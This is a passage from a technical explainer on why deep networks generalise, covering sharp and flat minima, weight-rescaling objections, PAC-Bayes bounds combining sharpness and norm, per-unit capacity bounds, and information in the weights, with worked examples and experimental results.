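They ran only ten steps of an optimiser to find the highest loss, so the true value can be larger than the measured one.

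Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training set. They trained each network five times at each batch size, stopping when the loss no longer improved. The table gives average test accuracy and average sharpness at ε = 0.001. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and TIMIT is a collection of recorded speech.

| Network and data | Accuracy, small batch | Accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
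|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

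Large batches gave sharper minima and lower test accuracy in all six cases, although training accuracy was high throughout. The size of the increase in sharpness does not predict the size of the drop in test accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than 160-fold and test accuracy fell by 0.2 points. In the shallow network on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose about ninefold and test accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

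Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in small-batch gradients, which they argued would push the weights out of a sharp minimum but not a flat one. To support this, they trained with small batches, then switched to large ones. After enough small-batch training, the large-batch phase also ended in a flatter minimum with good test accuracy.

Their attempts to repair large-batch training are evidence against sharpness as the cause of poor generalisation. When they shifted, rotated and reflected the training images, the large-batch networks generalised about as well as the small-batch ones, and better in two cases out of four. In those two cases the large-batch networks still had sharpness values of 469 and 271, so good generalisation did not require a flat minimum by this measure.

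Batch size itself may also matter less than the experiment suggests. With the same number of passes through the data, a larger batch means fewer weight updates, and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributed the lower accuracy to these missing updates. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later experiments removed the difference in accuracy by adjusting the number of updates, and training on ImageNet lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192 images.

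### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights between layers can greatly change the flatness of a minimum without changing the function the network computes.

The network with two weights from the discussion of norms is enough to illustrate this. Suppose that it has to output 1 for the input 1, and that the loss is the squared error. For positive w₁, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. At such a point the Hessian is

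| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2w₂² | 2 |
| w₂ | 2 | 2w₁² |

The Hessian's determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, 2(w₁² + w₂²). The largest eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1). The second minimum is therefore about fifty times as sharp as the first, although both represent the same function.

Dinh and colleagues proved general versions for each common definition of flatness:

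- Rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as large as one likes, at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. In a deep network it can do this to many eigenvalues at once. Among the non-zero eigenvalues, the number that may stay small is at most the number of weights in the smallest layer.
- Worst-case sharpness has the same defect. One can shrink the first layer until its norm is no larger than the search radius and enlarge the next layer to compensate. The search region then includes a first layer of zeros, for which the network ignores its input.
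- The volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss is infinite at every minimum of such a network, so it cannot distinguish one minimum from another. In the two-weight example, the region where the loss stays below ε has a width of 2√ε/w₁ at each w₁. The region becomes ever narrower as w₁ grows, but its total area is still infinite.

They found no similar problem with another version of Keskar and colleagues' measure, which searches only a random subspace of the weights.

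Other changes of coordinates cause the same problem. Weight normalisation writes a unit's weight vector as a length times v/‖v‖ and trains the length and v separately. Multiplying v by 10 leaves the function unchanged and divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Rescaling v can therefore make any minimum look arbitrarily flat or sharp in these coordinates. Dinh and colleagues expected batch normalisation to behave similarly, and all six of Keskar and colleagues' networks used it.

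The theorems show that rescaled minima exist, but not that SGD finds them. Networks trained from ordinary initialisations may have reasonably balanced weights, in which case a correlation between flatness and test accuracy can be real. An explanation based on flatness then also needs to account for why the weights are balanced and specify the coordinates used to measure flatness.

Even with the coordinates fixed, flatness may not be sufficient for generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* and found that whether flatness implies generalisation depends on the architecture and the data. In some settings it provably does. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail to generalise. In a third group, such solutions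 also exist but the algorithms still generalise, so something other than flatness must account for their success.

Dinh and colleagues traced the problem to the original description-length argument. A change of coordinates alters flatness but not the KL divergence between two distributions, provided both are transformed. This suggests returning to the KL divergence, which PAC-Bayes theory uses to give a generalisation guarantee.

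### From the PAC-Bayes bound to sharpness plus norm

Let train(w) be the error of a network with weights w on the training set, and new(w) its error on new data. The posterior is the distribution of w + ν, where ν is random noise, and the prior is again independent of the data. The bound that Neyshabur and colleagues use states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the m training examples,

avg new(w+ν) ≤ avg train(w+ν) + √(K · avg train(w+ν)) + K

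where K = 2(KL + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1), KL is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, and the averages are over the noise.

The divergence appears because, for a network fixed before the data arrive, the probability that its training error is far below its true error falls exponentially with m. For most training sets, networks with such misleading training errors therefore make up only a tiny share of the prior, so a posterior that concentrates on them must have a large KL divergence from the prior.

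Neyshabur and colleagues obtained their measure from this bound in four steps:

1. Simplify the right-hand side. If K is at least 1, the bound is trivially true, because no error exceeds 1. If K is below 1, then K ≤ √K, and the second term is also at most √K. The two terms together are at most 2√K, which is less than 4√((KL + ln(2m/δ))/m) for any realistic m.
2. Add and subtract the training error without noise, train(w). The difference avg train(w+ν) − train(w) is the expected sharpness. Unlike worst-case sharpness, it averages over random changes to the weights.
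3. Choose a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ for every weight, and Gaussian noise with the same σ. In Hinton and van Camp's formula, s then equals τ, so the logarithm and the two variances cancel and each weight contributes w_i²/(2σ²).
4. Add up the contributions, which gives KL = ‖w‖²/(2σ²).

The result is

avg new(w+ν) ≤ train(w) + expected sharpness + 4√( (‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ)) / m )

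For m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2m/δ) is about 14.5. If the squared norm is 100, then at σ = 0.1 the divergence is 5,000 nats and the last term is about 1.27, which is too large to guarantee anything. Raising σ to 1 reduces the divergence to 50 nats and the term to 0.14, but the larger noise disturbs the network more, so the expected sharpness rises. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* has a slightly tighter constant, which reduces the last term from 1.27 to 0.90 at σ = 0.1 and from 0.14 to 0.10 at σ = 1.

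One can choose σ after training from a grid fixed in advance, as with β in the spectral-norm proof. For a grid of ten values, one replaces δ with δ/10, which adds only 2.3 to the 14.5.

### What the norm corrects

Low expected sharpness does not guarantee generalisation unless the norm is also controlled. Multiplying all the weights of a network that fits its training set by 100 leaves its predictions unchanged, but makes noise of a fixed size a hundred times smaller relative to the weights. Larger factors bring the expected sharpness arbitrarily close to zero, even for a network that has memorised random labels.

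The norm term removes this loophole. Increasing both the weights and σ by a factor c leaves the noisy network's predictions and ‖w‖²/(2σ²) unchanged. So when the loss is the error rate, the trade-off between expected sharpness and divergence does not depend on the overall scale of the weights. Like the margin in the norm-based bounds, expected sharpness prevents one from lowering the measure simply by shrinking the weights.

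Combining sharpness with norm does not answer the objection of Dinh and colleagues. In the two-weight example, the expected sharpness is (w₁² + w₂²)σ² + σ⁴. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) with σ = 0.1 raises it from 0.02 to 1.00 and raises the divergence from 100 nats to about 5,000. Sharpness and norm increase together, so neither compensates for the other. The PAC-Bayes bound holds for both sets of weights but is much weaker for the second. Because the theorem allows w to depend on the training set in any way, one can rebalance a network before evaluating the bound, but the measure then describes the rebalanced weights instead of the ones that training produced.

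Neyshabur and colleagues also suggest noise that grows with the size of each weight, with standard deviation σ_i = α|w_i| + β, and give the divergence as Σ w_i²/(2σ_i²). If β = 0, rescaling no longer matters, but every non-zero weight contributes exactly 1/(2α²), so the divergence is just a multiple of the number of non-zero weights. The formula also holds only if the prior has the same standard deviations as the noise. These depend on the trained weights, and the theorem does not allow the prior to do so. With a prior fixed in advance, the logarithm and the variances no longer cancel.

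### The premises of the bound

The guarantee is for a network's average performance when noise is added to its weights, whereas people use the trained network without noise. The margin argument behind the spectral-norm bound closes this gap, but only for noise too small to change the scores by more than a fraction of the margin. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, proved a bound for a single network drawn at random from a Gibbs posterior, which weights the prior towards networks with low training loss. The bound improves when networks with a similar or lower training error take up a large share of the prior. This supports the idea behind wide minima and avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found, because the total volume of a prior is 1. Maurer extends the result to a class of similar algorithms, but SGD does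 not draw its solutions from a Gibbs posterior.

Using equal noise in all directions is convenient but restrictive, because the noise must be small enough for the steepest directions, even if much more noise in the others would barely raise the loss. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around large-batch solutions rose steeply only within a subspace about 5% the size of the whole space.

Suppose a network has a million weights and a squared norm of 100, and tolerates noise of 0.01 in 5% of directions and 0.1 in the rest. Using noise of 0.01 in every direction gives a divergence of 500,000 nats in Neyshabur and colleagues' form. If the noise matches each direction's tolerance and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is about 95,000 nats. Dziugaite and Roy instead optimise the noise numerically.

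When every weight receives equal noise, the term ‖w‖²/(2σ²) is also closely related to the number of weights. If σ equals the typical (root-mean-square) size of a weight, this term is exactly half the number of weights. In a network with ten times as many weights as training examples, the last term of the bound falls below 1 only if σ is at least about nine times the typical weight. So besides having a small norm, the network must stay accurate under noise much larger than its individual weights.

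The prior also need not be centred at zero. It can be centred at the random initial weights, because they do not depend on the data. The squared distance the weights travel during training then replaces the squared norm. This is usually a more natural measure of what training has changed, but it does not automatically favour the solutions that generalise better. In Keskar and colleagues' experiments, small-batch solutions ended 3 to 10 times as far from the starting point as large-batch ones, so they would have to tolerate noise 3 to 10 times as large to have the same divergence. They may well have done so, since they were flatter, but worst-case sharpness is not enough to establish this because the bound depends on the average effect of noise.

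### Theorem 1: what keeps a deep network flat

For a linear classifier, sharpness depends only on the norm of the weights. In a deep network, it also depends on how the weights in successive layers line up. For example, suppose two hidden units have incoming weights (1, 0.01) and outgoing weights (0.01, 1). Both layers have a norm of about 1, but each strong connection leads to a weak one, so an input of 1 gives an output of 0.02. If both units stay active, noise of 0.01 in each weight changes the output by about 0.014, or 70%. With outgoing weights of (1, 0.01), the output is about 1 and the same noise changes it by about 1.4%.

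Neyshabur and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the expected sharpness of a ReLU network with L layers under three conditions:

- **C1, no weak interactions between layers.** If one cuts a stretch of consecutive layers in two at layer c, the Frobenius norm of the whole product must be at least μ/√h_c times the product of the norms of the two parts. Here h_c is the number of units at the cut, and the matrices include only the units that are active for the given input. A small μ allows layers that nearly cancel, as in the example above.
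- **C2, few units close to switching.** In each layer, the share of units whose input before the ReLU is at most t must not exceed C₂·t. Otherwise a little noise could switch many units on or off.
- **C3, no unit with outsized weights.** The largest squared norm of any unit's incoming weights must be at most C₃² times the average over the layer, counting only active units in the total. Switching on a unit with very large weights could change the output drastically.

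The proof first keeps every unit in its original state, on or off, so that the network acts as a product of matrices. Adding noise to each matrix and multiplying out gives one term for every combination of noisy and original layers, and C1 limits the size of each. Together these terms change the output by at most a factor of ∏(1 + γ_i) − 1, where

γ_i = σ_i·√(h_i·h_(i−1)) / (μ²·‖W_i‖_F)

The numerator is the typical Frobenius norm of the noise in layer i, so γ_i is the relative size of the noise divided by μ². The proof then adds the effect of units that switch, using C2 to bound their number and C3 to bound their influence. If the loss changes at most in proportion to the output, the result also bounds the expected sharpness.

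The theorem avoids the exponential growth with depth that affects many norm-based bounds. If γ_i = κ/L in every layer, the product ∏(1 + γ_i) is at most e^κ, however many layers there are. The divergence term then grows only linearly with depth.

To test the conditions, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a ten-layer network on MNIST, with 1,000 hidden units per layer and more than ten million parameters. They found μ ≥ 1/4, C₂ ≤ 5 and C₃ ≤ 3. These values are moderate, so the conditions seem realistic, at least for this architecture and data. But none of the conditions refers to the labels, so satisfying them is not enough to distinguish a network that generalises from one that has memorised.

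The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for the network on which they tested it. Setting γ_i = κ/L makes the noise in each layer proportional to that layer's norm. The norms then cancel in the divergence, leaving the number of weights, and the last term of the bound becomes

√( (1/m) · ( L²·Σ h_i·h_(i−1) / (μ⁴κ²) + ln(2m/δ) ) )

up to logarithmic factors. With ten layers, ten million weights, μ = 1/4 and 50,000 training images, this is about 2,300/κ. It falls below 1 only if κ exceeds 2,300, and noise that large makes the sharpness part of the bound astronomically large. The theorem identifies structural properties that keep a deep network flat, but in this form its guarantee still depends on the parameter count.

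## Neyshabur and colleagues' tests on random labels, bad minima and wide networks

Neyshabur and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether the proposed measures are lower for networks that generalise better. They compared the four norm measures, worst-case sharpness, and expected sharpness combined with KL divergence.

In two of the experiments, Neyshabur and colleagues used a modified VGG network with eight convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 512 units. They trained it by SGD with batches of 64, a fixed learning rate and no weight decay, and stopped when the cross-entropy loss fell below 0.0001. Before computing any norm, they converted the network to an equivalent one without batch normalisation. They then divided the norm by the margin.

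### True and random labels

Neyshabur and colleagues trained a VGG network on subsets of CIFAR-10 of increasing size, with either true or random labels, and reached zero training error every time. They expected a good complexity measure to grow almost linearly with the number of random labels, since the network has to fit each one separately, but only slowly with the number of true labels.

All four norm measures were higher for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true labels, and the difference widened as the training set grew, most clearly for the Frobenius norms and the ℓ2 path norm. Some growth on random labels follows from the definition of capacity. The slower growth on true labels is more informative because no theorem guarantees it.

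Worst-case sharpness did less well. Neyshabur and colleagues searched for the highest nearby loss with 2,000 steps of gradient ascent, whereas Keskar and colleagues had used ten. Networks trained on random labels were sharper than those trained on true labels in the larger cases, but less sharp in the smaller ones. The paper's text describes the smaller cases as smaller networks, although the caption refers to one architecture trained on subsets of the data.

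### Plots of expected sharpness against KL divergence

Neyshabur and colleagues plotted expected sharpness and KL divergence against each other instead of numerically optimising the noise level in the PAC-Bayes bound, because the bound does not combine the two quantities tightly.

Each trained network gives a curve with one point for each noise level. To compare two networks, one can choose an expected sharpness, such as 0.05, find the noise level that raises each network's average training loss by that amount, and compare the divergences at those noise levels. The network with the lower divergence has the lower complexity at that sharpness. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the chosen sharpness.

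A short calculation shows what the height of a curve measures. Suppose that every weight receives equal noise with a small standard deviation σ, and let T be the trace of the Hessian. Near a minimum, the expected sharpness is about ½σ²T, so a sharpness of 0.05 requires σ² = 0.1/T. The divergence is then

‖w‖²/(2σ²) = 5·T·‖w‖²

With T = 1,000 and a squared norm of 100, this gives 500,000 nats. A network with half the trace but four times the squared norm gives 1,000,000 nats, so its complexity is higher even though it is flatter.

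The published plots use noise with standard deviation α(10|w_i| + 1) for weight w_i, and average the loss over 1,000 random draws. They show the divergence as (1/α²)·Σ(w_i/(10|w_i| + 1))². Raising a weight from 0.1 to 1 multiplies its contribution to this sum by only 3.3, compared with 100 for the squared norm. Because the noise depends on the trained weights, the plots are useful for comparing networks but do not guarantee a limit on their error.

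The curves were much lower for true labels than for random ones. At a sharpness of 0.05, the networks trained on random labels had a larger divergence. Their curves also rose more as the training set grew. Expected sharpness combined with norm therefore passed the test that worst-case sharpness had failed.

### Minima made bad on purpose

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared different solutions for the same training set, whereas the random-label experiment compares networks trained on different labels. They trained VGG networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a "confusion set" of other CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and varied the size of the confusion set. Every network fitted the 10,000 correctly labelled images perfectly, but test error rose as the confusion set grew.

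The norms helped to predict which of these networks generalised better, while worst-case sharpness was again a poor predictor. In the plots of sharpness against divergence, networks with higher test error had a larger divergence at the same expected sharpness.

This is a milder version of the random-label test. A network trained with 5,000 confusing examples has to fit 5,000 random labels, so we would expect its complexity to rise. Comparing networks trained on identical data with different optimisers or batch sizes would be a harder test. One of the paper's conference referees asked for such comparisons, and for tests across architectures. Neyshabur and colleagues replied that even very simple variation in architecture was hard to study with these measures. The published paper does not compare optimisers or batch sizes.

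The experiment shows that some minima generalise poorly. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) confirmed this by adding a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on additional images from the same source. An absence of bad minima therefore can't explain good generalisation, although bad minima may be rare enough that ordinary training seldom reaches them.

### Networks of growing width

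In the third experiment, Neyshabur and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, without batch normalisation or dropout, and varied the number of hidden units. As in the earlier experiment by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, test error kept falling as units were added beyond the 32 needed to fit the training data.

All the norm measures fell as network width increased to 128 units. Beyond that width, the Frobenius and ℓ1 path measures rose, even though test error continued to improve. The spectral norm also rose somewhat beyond 512 units. The curves of sharpness against divergence moved down as width increased to 128 units, but they did not account for the improvement in wider networks.

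The ℓ2 path norm looked better, but the plots omit the width factor in its capacity bound. Going from 128 to 1,024 units multiplies this factor by eight, so the bound falls only if the squared path norm divided by the squared margin falls more than eightfold. With the factor included, neither the ℓ2 path norm nor the spectral norm explained the results. One referee had judged these two the best measures because their plotted values seemed to follow test error in both this experiment and the previous one, but that judgement does not apply to the capacity bounds.

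Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the measures they examined could not explain everything observed about generalisation. They found no measure that was clearly the best, but thought that some combination of expected sharpness and norms captured much of the behaviour. They left open how the choice of optimiser keeps complexity low.

### Measuring each hidden unit from its starting point

Part of the rise in norm comes from the random initial weights. If each of h hidden units starts with an incoming weight vector of length r, the hidden layer's squared Frobenius norm is hr² before training, so it grows with width even if training barely changes the weights.

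Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, removed the contribution of the initial weights by measuring how far each unit moves from its starting point. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 32,768 units on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), without weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 units were enough for zero training error, but much wider networks still generalised better.

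In wide networks, the hidden layer's Frobenius norm rose with width, while the layer's distance from its initial weights fell. A unit's trained weights were almost at right angles to its initial weights in small networks, but pointed in almost the same direction in large ones. This may be because a very wide random layer already contains many useful features, so training mainly has to select among them through the output weights.

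The new measure uses two quantities for each hidden unit j:

- **Unit capacity**, β_j = ‖u_j − u_j⁰‖, is the distance between the unit's trained incoming weights u_j and its initial ones u_j⁰.
- **Unit impact**, α_j = ‖v_j‖, is the length of the vector of its outgoing weights.

Both α_j and β_j fell faster than 1/√h as the width h increased, so the sum of the products α_jβ_j over all h units decreased. If they had fallen exactly as 1/√h, each product would have been proportional to 1/h and the sum would have stayed constant.

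For networks whose unit capacities and impacts stay within limits β_j and α_j fixed before training, the Rademacher complexity at margin γ is at most

(2√(2k) + 2)/(γm) · Σ_j α_j( β_j‖X‖_F + ‖u_j⁰X‖ )

Here k is the number of labels, and the columns of the matrix X are the m training inputs. The proof treats each hidden unit as a linear function followed by a ReLU. The unit's incoming weights can vary only within a distance β_j of a fixed starting point, and its outgoing weights limit its effect on the scores. Earlier proofs bounded the complexity of whole layers using their Lipschitz constants, which ignores the linear structure within each layer.

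Since the trained values of α_j and β_j are not known in advance, the final theorem covers a grid of possible values. Let U and V be the matrices of incoming and outgoing weights, U⁰ the initial value of U, and B the root-mean-square length of the inputs. With high probability, the error on new data exceeds the fraction of training examples with margins of γ or less by at most a quantity of order

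√k·B·‖V‖_F·(‖U − U⁰‖_F + ‖U⁰‖₂)/(γ√m) + √(h/m)

up to logarithmic factors. The spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues instead adds up the distances that the individual units move. If 1,024 units all move equally far, that sum is 32 times the Frobenius distance ‖U − U⁰‖_F.

The per-unit bound was the only one in the comparison that fell steadily as the network grew from 64 to 32,768 hidden units. The other norm-based bounds fell at first and then rose considerably. Above 1,024 units, the per-unit bound was lower than the VC-dimension bound. Dividing the margins by the new measure separated networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones.

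### How much a matching trend proves

These results show whether a measure rises or falls. Neyshabur and colleagues described their original comparison of capacities as very crude, suitable for trends but not for quantities. The same caution applies to the follow-up, in which the estimated capacities were still much larger than the number of training examples. Some of its plots divide each bound by its own maximum, which makes the trends easy to compare but hides how loose the bounds are.

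If a plot shows test error falling with width while a measure rises, that measure cannot by itself explain the improvement. Agreement between a measure and test error is weaker evidence, because many unrelated quantities may change in the same direction. For example, wider networks in the follow-up also needed fewer passes through the data to reach a cross-entropy loss of 0.01. Networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones, so training time would pass both the width test and the random-label test. A theorem supports the per-unit measure, but the plots alone do not show that the measure explains generalisation any better than training time does. Later studies quantified such agreement across large sets of networks.

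### Limits of the per-unit bound

The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, and the paper does not explain why SGD finds solutions in which each unit moves so little. According to the abstract of the 2019 conference version, *The role of over-parametrization in generalization of neural networks*, the bound follows test error within the range of the experiments and could "partly explain" the benefit of larger networks.

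The term √(h/m) grows with width. For 50,000 examples and 32,768 hidden units it is about 0.81, before constants and logarithmic factors, so the guarantee would be almost useless even if the other term were zero. In the experiments the other term was even larger. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues suspected that the √(h/m) term was an artefact of the proof. They also proved a version of the bound without this growth, but with a larger norm term. The two norm terms are of the same order if all units have similar norms.

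Neyshabur and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that the sum Σα_jβ_j is unavoidable for the class of networks described by α_j and β_j. They assumed that the initial weights were zero and chose inputs that make learning hard, so a particular network trained on photographs could still have a better guarantee.

Rescaling also changes the measure. Suppose training leaves a unit's incoming weights, of length r, at their initial value and gives it outgoing weights of length a. Its product α_jβ_j is then zero. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 raises the product to 0.9ar.

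Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, object that existing bounds based on distance from initialisation, including the per-unit one, grow with the square root of the width. Their bound uses a path norm, calculated by multiplying the distance each unit moves by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights, then adding the results across units. This can be much smaller than the product of Frobenius norms in the 2018 theorem. For example, if two units move by 0.1 and 1 and have single outgoing weights of 1 and 0.1, the path norm is 0.2 and the product of Frobenius norms is 1.01.

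The factor multiplying this path norm grows only logarithmically with width. A separate term, which depends on the hidden units' initial outputs, can still grow as units are added. In Lei and Xie's experiments, the full bound stayed below 1 even for heavily over-parametrised networks, but it too applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

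## Information in the weights as a measure of complexity

Norms measure how large a network's weights are, or how far training has moved them. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proposed measuring how much information the weights contain about the training set instead. By this measure, a network with millions of weights can still be simple, because most of them may contain almost no information about the data.

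### Four parts of the training loss

Mutual information applies to random quantities, so Achille and Soatto treat the whole training process as random. An unknown description θ of the data source is drawn from some distribution. The source generates a training set D of n images x with labels y, and training on D produces weights w, which also depend on the initial weights and the order of the batches. The information in the weights is the mutual information I(w;D), which is zero if the weights are independent of D.

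The cross-entropy loss, summed over the training set and averaged over this random process, then splits into four terms:

loss = H(y|x,θ) + I(θ;y|x,w) + KL − I(y;w|x,θ)

- **Intrinsic error**, H(y|x,θ), is the uncertainty about the labels that remains for someone who knows both the images and the source.
- **Sufficiency**, I(θ;y|x,w), is what the labels could still reveal about the source to someone who already has the weights. It shrinks as the weights capture more of the real pattern.
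- **Efficiency** is the average KL divergence of the best label predictions that the weights allow from the predictions that the network makes.
- **Memorisation**, I(y;w|x,θ), is the information about the labels that the weights contain beyond what the images and the source explain.

Cross-entropy equals the entropy H(y|x,w) plus the efficiency term, and the proof expands H(y|x,w) by writing H(y|x,w,θ) in two ways. It is H(y|x,w) minus the sufficiency term I(θ;y|x,w), and it is also the intrinsic error H(y|x,θ) minus the memorisation term I(y;w|x,θ). Equating the two gives H(y|x,w) = H(y|x,θ) + I(θ;y|x,w) − I(y;w|x,θ).

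Because the memorisation term has a minus sign, a network can lower its loss by memorising. For 50,000 random ten-class labels, the intrinsic error is about 115,000 nats. A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss equal to this intrinsic error, while one that memorises every label reduces its loss to zero.

However, the memorisation term covers only label noise. If every image has exactly one possible label, the intrinsic error is zero, so the memorisation term, which cannot exceed it, is also zero. All four terms are then zero both for a lookup table of clean training labels and for a network that has learned the real pattern. The decomposition therefore cannot distinguish the two, although it does explain why minimising the loss leads networks to fit random labels.

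### Why a penalty on information should prevent memorisation

Predicting as well as possible requires only information about θ, which is at most H(θ) nats however large the training set is. Memorising label noise takes more information with every example. If a random tenth of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong, fitting all 50,000 labels would take about 27,000 nats more than the real pattern requires. With 500,000 such images, it would take about 270,000 nats more.

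H(θ) is a finite limit only if θ takes discrete values. If θ consists of d continuous quantities, the information the examples reveal about it typically grows like (d/2)·ln n, which is still far slower than n. The argument also assumes that the source of real images has a short enough description for the difference to matter at realistic values of n, and no theorem guarantees this.

Adding the memorisation term back to the loss would remove the reward for memorising, but nobody can compute that term without knowing θ. Achille and Soatto use I(w;D) as an upper bound on it. I(w;D) is the sum of what the weights reveal about the source, I(w;θ), and what they reveal about this particular training set, I(w;D|θ), which includes any memorised labels. The new objective is to minimise

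loss + β · I(w;D)

where β is the price of one nat. The penalty applies to useful information as well, so a network underfits if β is too high. The same objective follows from a PAC-Bayes bound, in which the prior that makes the bound tightest on average turns the KL divergence into I(w;D).

### A version that can be computed

I(w;D) is the average KL divergence of the weight distribution after training on D from the distribution of weights over all possible training sets. The latter is out of reach, but replacing it with any fixed prior gives a number at least as large. Achille and Soatto choose the distributions so that this number has a simple formula:

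1. Multiply each trained weight by random noise with mean 1, whose logarithm is Gaussian with variance α_i. With α_i = 0.01, the weight varies by about 10% of its size.
2. Use a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/|w|. It gives the range from 0.01 to 0.1 the same probability as the range from 0.1 to 1.
3. Take the logarithm of each weight's size, which does not change the KL divergence. The prior is now uniform and the noisy weight is Gaussian, so the divergence is a constant minus the Gaussian's entropy. That entropy is ½ ln α_i plus another constant.

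Adding up the weights gives

Ĩ(w;D) = −½ Σ ln α_i + C

As in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box measure, each extra decimal digit of precision adds about 2.30 nats, but precision here is relative to the weight's size. Rescaling a ReLU unit therefore leaves every α_i unchanged, which avoids the objection of Dinh and colleagues. During training, the optimiser adjusts the α_i along with the weights. It lowers the noise where greater precision reduces the loss by more than it adds to the complexity penalty, and raises it elsewhere.

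### Information in weights and information in activations

The objective has the same form as the information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. Their version minimises H(y|z) + β·I(z;x), where z is a representation of a single input x, such as the outputs of a hidden layer. A good representation keeps what helps predict the label and discards the rest of the input. Tishby and colleagues later proposed that hidden layers first fit the labels and then compress their inputs, and that this compression causes good generalisation.

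*PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the objections to that proposal. Saxe and colleagues argued that the compression phase appears only with activation functions that level off at both ends, such as tanh, and not with ReLUs. Some networks also generalise well without compressing, or compress without generalising well. In addition, I(z;x) becomes trivial if the network is deterministic. The findings about compression concern the information a layer retains about one input, so they do not refute an account based on the information the weights retain about the training set, but determinism is a problem for both accounts.

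Achille and Soatto also connect the two quantities. For a single linear layer with uncorrelated inputs, they show that noise in the weights limits how much information the outputs carry about the input to roughly −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)) nats per output. The limit is 2.3 nats at α = 0.01 and 0.23 nats at α = 1. In a test on MNIST, they placed ten small squares at random over each digit. Raising β reduced the last convolutional layer's information about the squares, while its information about the digit stayed constant. They estimated these amounts with a second network, which does not guarantee accuracy.

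### The predicted switch at β = 1

For random labels, the theory predicts that a network will switch from memorising every label to memorising none as β rises above 1. Memorising one ten-class label reduces the loss by ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, but it requires at least 2.30 nats of information and so adds at least 2.30β to the penalty. For 50,000 labels, the loss falls by about 115,000 nats, while the penalty rises by at least 57,500 at β = 0.5 and 230,000 at β = 2. Since both changes are proportional to the number of labels, the switch should occur at the same β for any training set, and for any architecture large enough to memorise it.

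Real labels behave differently because one piece of information about the source can improve many predictions. Suppose a description of the source takes 10,000 nats and reduces the loss on each example by 2.30 nats. With 50,000 examples, the description is worth learning at any β up to 11.5, but with 5,000 examples the limit is 1.15. A network should therefore learn the pattern without memorising noise over some range of β above 1, and this range should widen as the training set grows.

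The prediction assumes that the optimiser finds the best solution and that the weights store labels without waste. Because Ĩ is an upper bound on the true information, storing a label may take more than 2.30 nats in practice, which would move the switch below 1.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

Achille and Soatto trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels, varying both β and the number of training images. They used batches of 500 to reduce SGD noise, and no weight decay. For each training set size, the network changed from fitting almost all the labels to fitting almost none near β = 1. The published map interpolates between the trained networks, so the location of this change is only approximate.

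They then trained AlexNet, an all-convolutional network and a residual network on 10,000 random labels, with β between 0.01 and 100. All three switched sharply from fitting the labels to failing to fit them before β reached 1. With true labels, networks could still fit the data over a large range of β above 1, and test accuracy was highest near β = 1.

To measure directly how much information memorising takes, Achille and Soatto fixed β at 0.1 and trained on 30,000 images with an increasing share of random labels. The information in the weights rose with the share, by about 3 nats per image when all the labels were random. This is reasonably close to the minimum of 2.30, given that it comes from an upper bound. If memorising a label took 3 nats at every β, the switch would come at a β of about 0.77, consistent with the switches observed below 1.

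These results confirm that the penalty prevents memorisation when its coefficient is near the predicted value. They do not show that ordinary networks generalise because their weights contain little information, since ordinary training has no such penalty. Achille and Soatto make the separate claim that SGD has a similar effect on its own.

Achille and Soatto also compared information with the number of weights as a measure of complexity. As they widened the all-convolutional network, its test error on CIFAR-10 levelled off instead of rising. When they kept the size fixed and varied β, test error followed the U-shaped curve of classical theory, with high error when the weights contained too little information to fit the data and again when they contained too much. This is only weak evidence that information is the better measure. Varying the strength of almost any effective regulariser can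 produce a U-shaped curve, because too much regularisation prevents learning and too little permits over-fitting.

Wang and colleagues tested ordinary training more directly, with a different estimate of the information:

n · (w − w₀)ᵀ F (w − w₀)

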